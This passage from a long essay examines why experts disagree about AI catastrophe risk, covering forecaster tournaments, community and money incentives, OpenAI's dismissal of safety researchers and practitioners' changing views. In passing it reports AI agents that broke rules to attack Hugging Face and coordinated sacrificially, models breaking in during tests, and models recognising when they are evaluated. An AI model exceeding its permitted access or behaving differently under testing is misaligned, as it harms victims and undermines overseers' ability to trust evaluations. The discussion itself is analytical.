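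Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't understand each other. It is much better evidence than a vocabulary test, because people who have spent 80 hours on a subject and can explain the opposing case have certainly encountered it. But it comes from only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. Superforecasters who had remained unconvinced through an earlier tournament on the same subject may be harder to persuade than an engineer who has never thought about it.

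The sceptics weren't indifferent to the danger, either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would change people's risk estimates. A good crux is informative and reasonably likely to come out either way. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming discovery. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.41%. She learns something in both cases, but if she is consistent, the average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, must still be 1%.

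One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it could, and the worried participants would worry less if several more years of progress passed without such a finding. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress weren't strong cruxes.

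The questions most likely to change the worried participants' minds tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had actually tried to gain power. The sceptics generally doubted that they could learn much about the future from an argument with many theoretical steps, but they said that a real demonstration would shift their views. Gates and Burns had heard much the same from machine-learning researchers. People like this have already heard the argument, and a single well-documented demonstration may do more to convince them than a better explanation of instrumental convergence.

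### A disagreement about timing

The groups were much closer on some questions about the longer term.

| Question | Sceptics (median) | Worried group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
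| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave very bad outcomes nearly as high a chance as the worried group did, partly because the thousand-year question counted more outcomes. The question about 2100 asked about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years. The thousand-year question also counted the loss of half the population, or an average rating of human well-being below 4 out of 10. The institute changed both the period and the outcomes, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the agreement.

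Still, both groups expected extremely capable AI this century, but their estimates of when it would replace people as the main influence on events differed by 405 years. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They also expected physical tasks to hold AI back and thought killing everyone would remain difficult. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many less intelligent species, including most large mammals on several continents. They thought humanity would be in serious trouble as soon as AI was much more capable than people.

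Events since then have partly tested the assumption of slow change. In the institute's 2022 tournament, from which the sceptics came, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. That is a reason to distrust the year 2450, but a sceptic could bring the date forward by centuries and still think that people would notice the danger and respond in time.

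## Whether community, career and money explain the split

The forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 understood each other's reasons and still disagreed. Perhaps people's views on AI also depend on who their friends are, what they do for a living and what they would lose by changing their minds.

Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who sympathised with effective altruism, criticised the movement after attending one of its conferences, held at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015 (NextBillion, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, 2015). According to *Effective altruism is a big tent*, he complained that a movement that had begun mostly with global poverty was turning to computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. At the risk of overgeneralising, he wrote, the computer science majors had persuaded each other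 that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. He thought the movement's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members" (quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?*, 2015).

A few months later, someone who had worried about AI since the community was much smaller replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves*. According to the reply, the first people to worry were more often mathematicians and philosophers, and computer scientists were relatively hard to convince. The belief was also more likely to cause despair than to make people feel like heroes, because early on nobody knew whether the problem had a solution, and most of those who worried thought they weren't qualified to look for one. Nearly all of them had already expected to do a great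 deal of good in other ways, such as reducing poverty, so they didn't need AI to feel useful. These claims are based on one person's acquaintances. People who decided they couldn't help may also have left the community, so that those who remained were the ones whose skills happened to fit.

The reply then gives the opposite case, in which the people worried about AI are chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors. They would have no professional bias, but hardly anyone would find their concern more convincing than that of computer scientists. Anyone who dismisses experts as biased and outsiders as ignorant leaves nobody whose judgement can count.

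Matthews could instead listen mainly to people who know the field but have little to gain from the alarm, such as the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who had hardly thought about the subject. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as that of the other respondents. A close-knit community is therefore a poor explanation for why moderate concern is so common among researchers, though it could help explain why the median among safety leaders was 25%.

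One commenter on the forum post suggested a better version of the charge, that computer scientists may be right about the problem but biased toward solving it through research rather than political lobbying. That suspicion was reasonable in 2015, but it fits less well now that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies have signed a letter about slowing development (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

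### A religion for programmers

Cegłowski expressed the same suspicion at greater length, and with more humor, in the cultural half of his Zagreb talk. He asked his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes coming to the door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view asks how they know and examines their evidence, while someone who takes the outside view notices that the strangers live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and shuts the door however good the evidence sounds. Cegłowski preferred the outside view partly because he knew how easily he could be persuaded. In his twenties he listened to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night, and sometimes pulled over because he was sure a UFO was about to abduct him.

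Maciej Cegłowski, who writes the blog Idle Words, disliked what he saw of the people who feared superintelligence. If trillions of future lives depend on AI, working on it matters more than malaria, war or global warming, and he thought this was a heavy burden to put on a 20-year-old developer. He also thought the idea was flattering, in an industry he described as full of rich men who think they are Batman, none of whom wants to be Robin. He called the belief a religion that even committed atheists can join, because they can imagine building a god without first believing in one. In his account, it offers an all-powerful being, several kinds of immortality and an approaching end of the world, and its leaders need money. He also thought that believers gained credibility with one another by having outlandish ideas, and that no experiment could yet correct them.

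MIRI replied that people can learn only so much about the outside world by studying human psychology. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, so telling them apart requires looking at their arguments and results. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second claim leads to a contradiction, so deriving a contradiction is a much better guide than mockery to who is right.

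MIRI accepted that it is reasonable to distrust people who look like cranks, but only until one has heard their arguments. This is good advice for people who can tell a sound argument from a merely clever one. Cegłowski said he couldn't, at least when very intelligent people were arguing about something nobody could test, and MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". So he had a decent reason to rely on the outside view in 2016. He would have less reason now, because some of the warnings were about agents that break rules to reach a goal, and people can read what such agents did at Hugging Face without following a long chain of reasoning.

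His religious comparison also applies to people who are optimistic about AI. One of his examples was Ray Kurzweil, a Google employee who is famous for his optimism about AI and believes he will never die. An engineer who expects to help end disease and death has at least as grand a purpose as one who hopes to prevent extinction.

### How the safety community works

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the AI safety community more systematically in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They asked how people interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk came to form a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

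Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and decides on a career reducing the risks of AI. She then takes a job at a technology company building large language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers that other members have posted on the forums. Each channel recruits people and produces knowledge. For example, a prize competition can attract newcomers as well as answers to the community's questions. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

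Money sped up the growth of the AI safety community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed a large sum to AI safety and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving, so it evidently didn't depend on one donor.

The study helps explain how concern about AI spreads, but it has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities, such as researchers who work on present harms. The wider field of machine learning also has conferences, job networks and prizes, and students who join it pick up its assumptions too. Without a comparison, the study cannot show whether the safety community is unusually good at making people agree.

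Critics have since focused on how insular the AI safety field is. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on work by Ahmed and colleagues to warn of a "monoculture", in which a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation has an outsized influence on policy. It proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the field's focus on technology led it to neglect AI's more complicated effects on society, though the field has since broadened.

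Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work together, live together and date each other, and who often depend on the same few donors. The largest donor is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI. It also pays for most of Transformer's work. Under its old name it helped to fund AI Impacts' surveys and the forecasters' project, so people who take the danger seriously have paid for much of the best evidence about who shares their concern. This funding is a reason to check the methods carefully, as critics of AI Impacts have done.

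David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Not publishing there saves time, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months. But a group that rarely hears from outsiders can miss its own mistakes. The publication Transformer cites a paper comparing research on "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. People who expect AI to go rogue may likewise read too much into an ambiguous transcript.

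People in the community still disagree about which research is worthwhile and how large the risk is. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided". Safety leaders' estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. Social pressure evidently hasn't made them agree on the size of the danger, though it may have made people feel awkward saying there is hardly any.

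### What the unconcerned stand to lose

Financial pressure can also help people stay calm. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab will own shares worth $2 million if she stays for two more years. If she decides that her work might be catastrophic, she may feel she has to leave and give up the money. Her departure would barely reduce the danger, because the lab would hire somebody else. She would bear almost all the cost of changing her mind, while any benefit would be spread over everyone alive. This could influence her without any dishonesty on her part, if she examines the arguments for danger a little more critically than the arguments against it.

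The same shares also give her a reason to believe that AI will become extremely capable, since their value depends on it. The most comfortable belief for her is that AI will be powerful and people will control it. The view that current methods are a dead end would suit her much less. It suits LeCun, whose company is selling an alternative, but he left Meta to build that alternative, so his belief probably came before his financial interest.

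In 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in an open letter covered by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The effect of such incentives is harder to find in surveys. Field's survey and that of O'Donovan and colleagues both found mostly small differences between researchers in companies and those in universities. If money largely determined what people believed, the company researchers should be much less worried.

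This comparison may miss some of the effect of money. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. A student who hopes to work at OpenAI already has some of the same incentives as its staff. The "industry" groups in these surveys also include many people whose employers would lose nothing if governments restricted frontier models.

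A company can also change what outsiders hear without changing what its staff believe. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. A former researcher at the company said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. If this is typical of frontier labs, their published research will make their researchers seem more optimistic than they are.

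Pride and love of the work may matter as much as money. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told TIME (*Yoshua Bengio*) how hard it was to accept that research he had expected to help humanity "may actually be catastrophic". For most of his career he had treated his research as a pure pursuit of knowledge and had not thought about its harmful uses, an approach he now calls "wrong and short-sighted".

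In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay, Yoshua Bengio links his own reluctance to face these risks to the strong disagreement among leading researchers who are otherwise rational and share humanist values. His account of himself is believable because it doesn't flatter him, but it is weaker evidence about his colleagues. A sceptic could have felt the same reluctance, overcome it, examined the arguments and found them unconvincing.

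### Doom as marketing

Some critics think that AI companies encourage fear of their own products because it helps sell them. Emily Bender, for example, has complained about "unsubstantiated claims of power." Transformer calls the practice "safety-washing" and contrasts it with the tobacco industry's concealment of the risks of smoking. The leaders of AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic, but that they are the responsible people to build it and should do so quickly, before somebody worse does. This makes the product sound powerful and the company trustworthy.

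However, the fear is much older than the products. Wiener and Good wrote about it in the 1960s, and MIRI has existed for about 25 years. Until quite recently, most academics regarded people who worried about existential risk as "very fringe", according to Krueger, so companies would hardly have chosen the subject to attract customers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly replied to Matthews that publicity about the danger probably harms the interests of many people in technology.

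OpenAI's internal review of papers may still fit the marketing theory, even though a company that wanted to frighten people would seem to have no reason to make bad news harder to publish. A company might well encourage its chief executive's vague warnings about future superintelligence while discouraging papers about faults in products its customers use today.

The attack on Hugging Face is a better test because the details were embarrassing. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records, and METR published findings that were bad publicity for OpenAI. Still, OpenAI could not have kept the attack entirely quiet, because another company was the victim, and cooperation may have been the least damaging choice. Companies probably do exploit fear of AI when it helps them, but there is little evidence that they created it or that the engineers who share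 it are pretending.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two people who worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack lost their jobs within weeks of METR's report. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

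OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement covered by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

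The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI said it dismissed Wang for opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't.

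Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, add that Wang opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke the rules while sincerely believing their actions were allowed.

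Outsiders can't settle the matter because OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations and METR declined to comment. OpenAI doesn't want to look like a company that punishes safety work, and the researchers will find it easier to get another job in the field if people think they lost their last one because of their principles.

An earlier case at the same company involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*. He says OpenAI dismissed him after he shared a memo about its poor security with the board. The company accused him of leaking information, which he says was not confidential. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays his account and cautions that it is only one side.

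The dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to say, whatever the real reasons for them. Someone who believes that Korbak lost his job for talking to METR has a reason to say less, even if that belief is mistaken. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. That would be a considerable change, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter about slowing development. If Korbak and colleagues are right, fewer public warnings from OpenAI's staff would not necessarily mean that fewer of them are worried.

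### What a motive can show

A motive can make someone's opinion worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an engineer who knows the system warns that it is. If she would give that warning for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, it should raise the reader's estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

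The reader then learns that all the engineer's friends fear AI and that she would have given the same warning 80% of the time even if the system were harmless. She was therefore equally likely to give it whether the system was dangerous or safe, so the reader's estimate goes back to 10%. Lowering it further would take evidence about the system itself.

The calculation works the same way for an engineer with valuable shares who says that the system is safe. If he would say so 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't, his reassurance lowers the estimated chance that it is unsafe from 10% to about 3%. If he would say so equally often whether or not it is safe, the estimate stays at 10%. A reader who dismisses the first engineer because of friendship but ignores the second engineer's shares will get too low an estimate.

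Insularity affects how much evidence several opinions provide together. If three engineers like the first one examine the system independently and all call it dangerous, the reader's estimate should rise from 10% to about 88%. If two of them are only repeating the third, it should rise to 31%, as it would if only one had given an opinion. Real communities fall somewhere in between, as does a company whose engineers all rely on one team's safety tests.

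An opinion is more informative when the person stating it has something to lose by doing so. Suppose an engineer with a lot to lose would warn about a dangerous system 40% of the time and about a harmless one 5% of the time. If the system had a 10% chance of being dangerous, her warning should raise that to 47%, more than a warning from someone who can speak freely. But it can be hard to tell who loses by stating a view. An engineer who leaves a lab in protest may lose her shares but gain her friends' admiration, while a safety researcher who decides that the danger is small may lose his friends but get a much better salary.

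## What has changed practitioners' minds

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years when he left Google in the spring of 2023 and began to warn about them. Other practitioners have since explained how they came to worry, some while still working at frontier labs. Friends and salaries do less to explain these people's views, which changed while their work and colleagues often stayed much the same.

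### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. The latest models could do things he hadn't expected so soon, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He had also begun to suspect that digital systems learn in a better way than brains do.

Hinton had long assumed that making neural networks more like brains would improve them, but he came to think the brain might be the weaker design. A large language model has far fewer connections than a human brain but knows much more than any one person, so he thought it might have a better way of learning. Identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn, while a person can pass on only what she manages to explain. If 1,000 copies each read a different 1,000 documents and the developers combine the changes to their internal numbers, every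 copy benefits from a million documents.

Yoshua Bengio's expectations changed similarly. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that many leading researchers, himself included, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could arrive within years or decades. He was also asking people to convince him not to worry, because he would be "so much happier" if they did. Nobody had, and he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares's book, collects this and similar remarks.

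The argument that people might lose control of a very capable machine was more than 60 years old by then, but Hinton and Bengio now expected to see such a machine much sooner. Other researchers also moved their forecasts earlier without becoming more worried, since the median risk estimate in AI Impacts' surveys stayed at 5%. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same models and decided they were a dead end. Unexpectedly fast progress seems to alarm mainly people who already believe, or are ready to believe, that a machine more capable than its makers would be hard to control.

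Hinton said on the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In 2024 he had put his own estimate above 50%. He may not have become less worried, because he has said he usually quotes a lower figure out of respect for colleagues who think the danger is smaller.

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because this research seemed to offer a technical solution. He evidently still sees a serious problem, since Forlini wrote in October that LeCun was the only one of the three who wasn't deeply concerned.

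### A letter about pace

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, while the programmer Simon Willison counts 1,324. The letter warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing this work.

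The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, so people with very different views could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which humanity has to coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would be safe and serve the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would make it widely known that the companies might need to coordinate.

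Boaz Barak of OpenAI also signed. Two weeks earlier, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he had imagined AI going badly wrong, but began by saying that a golden age was quite possible. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could sign because she expects a few chaotic years of cyberattacks. The signatures are good evidence that many people at these companies worry about speed, but they don't show how many expect a catastrophe.

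Signing was also fairly safe. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so many employees were only agreeing with their bosses. A slowdown that applies to everyone would also hurt their own company less than if it slowed down alone.

### A resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on the early training of models, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

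He complained that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible lab and was therefore racing to get there first, and that OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his breaking point was the combination of pressure to win and models that are getting harder to monitor. Models that can detect when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of his work. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he was afraid that it would have to.

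Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, which cost him money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His main request was to other researchers at the labs. Fortune (2026) reports that he asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" and urged them to call for different conditions, but he left it to others to say what those conditions should be.

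Several researchers who still worked at the labs agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said the fear was common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely extinction was, but he thought that at the current pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

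Paul Christiano, who invented the method of training models on people's preferences between answers, announced the next day that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that once AI can do all of AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than roughly the past nine years. He thinks people would permanently lose control of the resulting superintelligence unless alignment improved a great deal, and that most people could then die. He asks developers to strengthen their precautions, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the risks and agree on shared standards.

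Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others recorded videos for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report on the videos as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, disagreed with the reasoning behind the July letter. He thought companies were exaggerating their need to coordinate, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down".

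| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | No date reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano | The same | Within three years | 15% |

Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are at least twice the 5% median of AI Impacts' conference authors, and Christiano's three-year estimate is three times that median. His 4% estimate is slightly below the median but covers only one year. He says his numbers convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is and don't come from a model. In November he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). This is compatible with his 4% estimate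 because such a system might exist without turning on anyone. He also made a more definite request than he had in September, that labs stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### Surprise at what models can do

Signatories of the July letter often say that AI's progress surprised them. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years testing what models can do and still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also of Google, has worked in AI for a decade and keeps finding that it advances faster than she expected, however often she updates her predictions. Someone whose forecasts are always too low has good reason to change their forecasting method as well as the forecast. But they could fully correct their forecasts of AI's capabilities without concluding that AI will be dangerous.

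In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a slower change of mind. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the risks of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini later concluded that he had been "right for the wrong reasons". The model was harmless because it was incompetent, so its harmlessness was not evidence about its successors.

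Carlini now worries most about people using AI to do harm with little effort. A criminal used to need hours or days of research into a victim to write a convincing scam email, so it was worth doing only for rich targets. A model can do the research in minutes, without the guilt that might stop a person. He considers extinction less likely, but sees it as the far end of the same range of risks and wants the people who worry about each end to stop fighting. His worry didn't keep him from joining a frontier lab. He wrote the essay during the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic.

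Programmers see these advances unusually closely because AI now does so much of their own work. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 64% said AI was not a threat to their job, down slightly from 68% a year earlier. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. On average, they used the company's model for about 60% of their work, though more than half could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Many enjoyed being able to take on more, some feared losing their skills, and one felt they were coming to work each day to put themselves out of a job.

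This is weak evidence about catastrophe, because the questions were about jobs and skills, the interviews come from a company that sells the tool, and AI has improved a great deal since. An engineer who watches a model finish her week's work in an hour learns that it is capable, but whether she becomes afraid of it may depend on what she sees it do when it gets stuck.

### Misbehaviour

Dan Selsam, who has worked on AI for over 15 years and at OpenAI for almost five, used to expect that language models, like earlier kinds of AI, would become ordinary, limited tools once researchers worked out what they could and couldn't do. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, he writes that he still thinks the models are worse than people in important ways, particularly because they need so much data to learn anything. He no longer thinks this limits the danger much, because AI research mostly consists of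 improving a few measurable scores, and today's models already help with that.

His argument has two premises. The first is that training gives models goals that nobody intended, which they sometimes go to extremes to reach. The second is that a model able to overpower humanity would have many more ways to reach those goals. His evidence for the first premise includes the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He agrees with sceptics that basic precautions could have prevented the attack, but he doubts that anyone who knew about all the mistakes in advance would have predicted that agents would sacrifice themselves for the group.

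Selsam finds these sacrifices worrying because the agents had picked up a tendency their developers hadn't chosen or foreseen. That seems a fair reading of the attack. The rest of his case is harder to test, because he expects future models to recognise tests and behave well in them, so good results would not reassure him. He may be right, but then very little could change his mind back, except perhaps a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal calculations.

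Selsam doesn't think developing frontier AI at a more careful pace will be enough. He also sees researchers losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of work that models do for them. He considers handing over the work part of the danger, because people who depend on a model's explanations are in a poor position to notice when it misleads them.

Misbehaviour by AI systems seems to have confirmed some people's fears rather than created them. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon said the attack on Hugging Face helped spur him to speak out, but that the problem was broader. Christiano wrote that the incidents showed that the danger of training agents to maximise reward was no longer just theoretical. He had already been worried for years, and in 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the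 arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

Anthropic changed how it explained incidents involving its models. In July it called three break-ins by its models failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it said that faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible but that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to break in.

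### Colleagues and the freedom to speak

Hardly anyone says they became worried because their colleagues were, but people may not notice this influence or may not like to admit it. An Anthropic researcher quoted in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) wrote that an AI developer's more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, senior staff may know something that junior staff don't. Companies may also have promoted people who shared the founders' fears, or the first people to join may have been the ones who took superintelligence most seriously.

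The replies to Coxon came within about three days, too quickly for most of the people who wrote them to have just changed their minds. They probably already held these views and shared them once someone else had spoken up. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that preventing this had been his job.

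Leaving a job can make it easier to talk about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he left Google so that he could discuss them without considering how it would affect the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Resigning changed what the public heard from them but not their views, since both men were worried before they left.

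Hubinger and Nanda spoke out without leaving their jobs, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A surge of public warnings may therefore mean that staff have become more worried, more willing to speak, or both.

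### Practitioners who stayed unmoved

Nathan Lambert, who builds language models, followed the same events and still thinks complete extinction is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Coxon was sincere and that many frontier lab employees share Coxon's views. But Lambert thinks life at the labs distorts their judgement. He and his friends outside the labs find that people inside them work with a "religious energy".

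Lambert also offers a kinder explanation, which is that many of these researchers trust their next forecast because they bet on AI before almost anyone else and have been right repeatedly. He admits they have predicted AI's abilities better than he could have, but he thinks they are wrong about self-improvement. He expects AI agents to become superhuman at more kinds of work while remaining poor at intuition and creativity, and people's decisions about how to build models and allocate resources to keep slowing progress. He calls this "lossy self-improvement", and notes that nobody has yet seen the accumulating efficiency gains that an intelligence explosion would require.

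Lambert thinks cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks deserve serious debate, and that the labs aren't watching their models closely enough. He thinks the agents were trying to do the task they had been given, using skills nobody knew they had. A reader objected that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and were never supposed to work together, and guessed that the real disagreement was about how capable AI will become, since a plateau would be much easier to manage. That guess seems right, because Lambert accepts most of the facts that alarm Selsam. Lambert also says he has something to lose from the alarm, because he supports open models and a frightened government might restrict them.

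Some security practitioners also saw a familiar kind of problem. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He wouldn't predict the future, and he thought alignment looked much harder than his own work, but people could start improving security now. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassured by past experience. Engineers had built their defences for human attackers, who have to sleep, and she thought 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

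Newport had heard a warning like Coxon's before, in 2023, when a former OpenAI engineer was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. It didn't happen. One false alarm is a reason to discount the date in the next warning, though Coxon and Christiano also rely on evidence from 2026 that the engineer didn't have. LeCun dismisses both the prediction and the people making it. He told Forlini that effective altruists at the labs suffer from "paranoia", and that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running the worst marketing campaign imaginable. The *Financial Times* has reported that some staff at the labs sought counselling or took time off out of fear that their work could cause serious harm, which suggests that their fear is sincere but doesn't show whether it is justified.

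### The people nobody hears from

Practitioners who have become less worried are much harder to find. Bengio's remark about optimism is a rare public example. Others appear in studies that follow up with everyone in a group, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's project, where six of the worried participants lowered their estimates.

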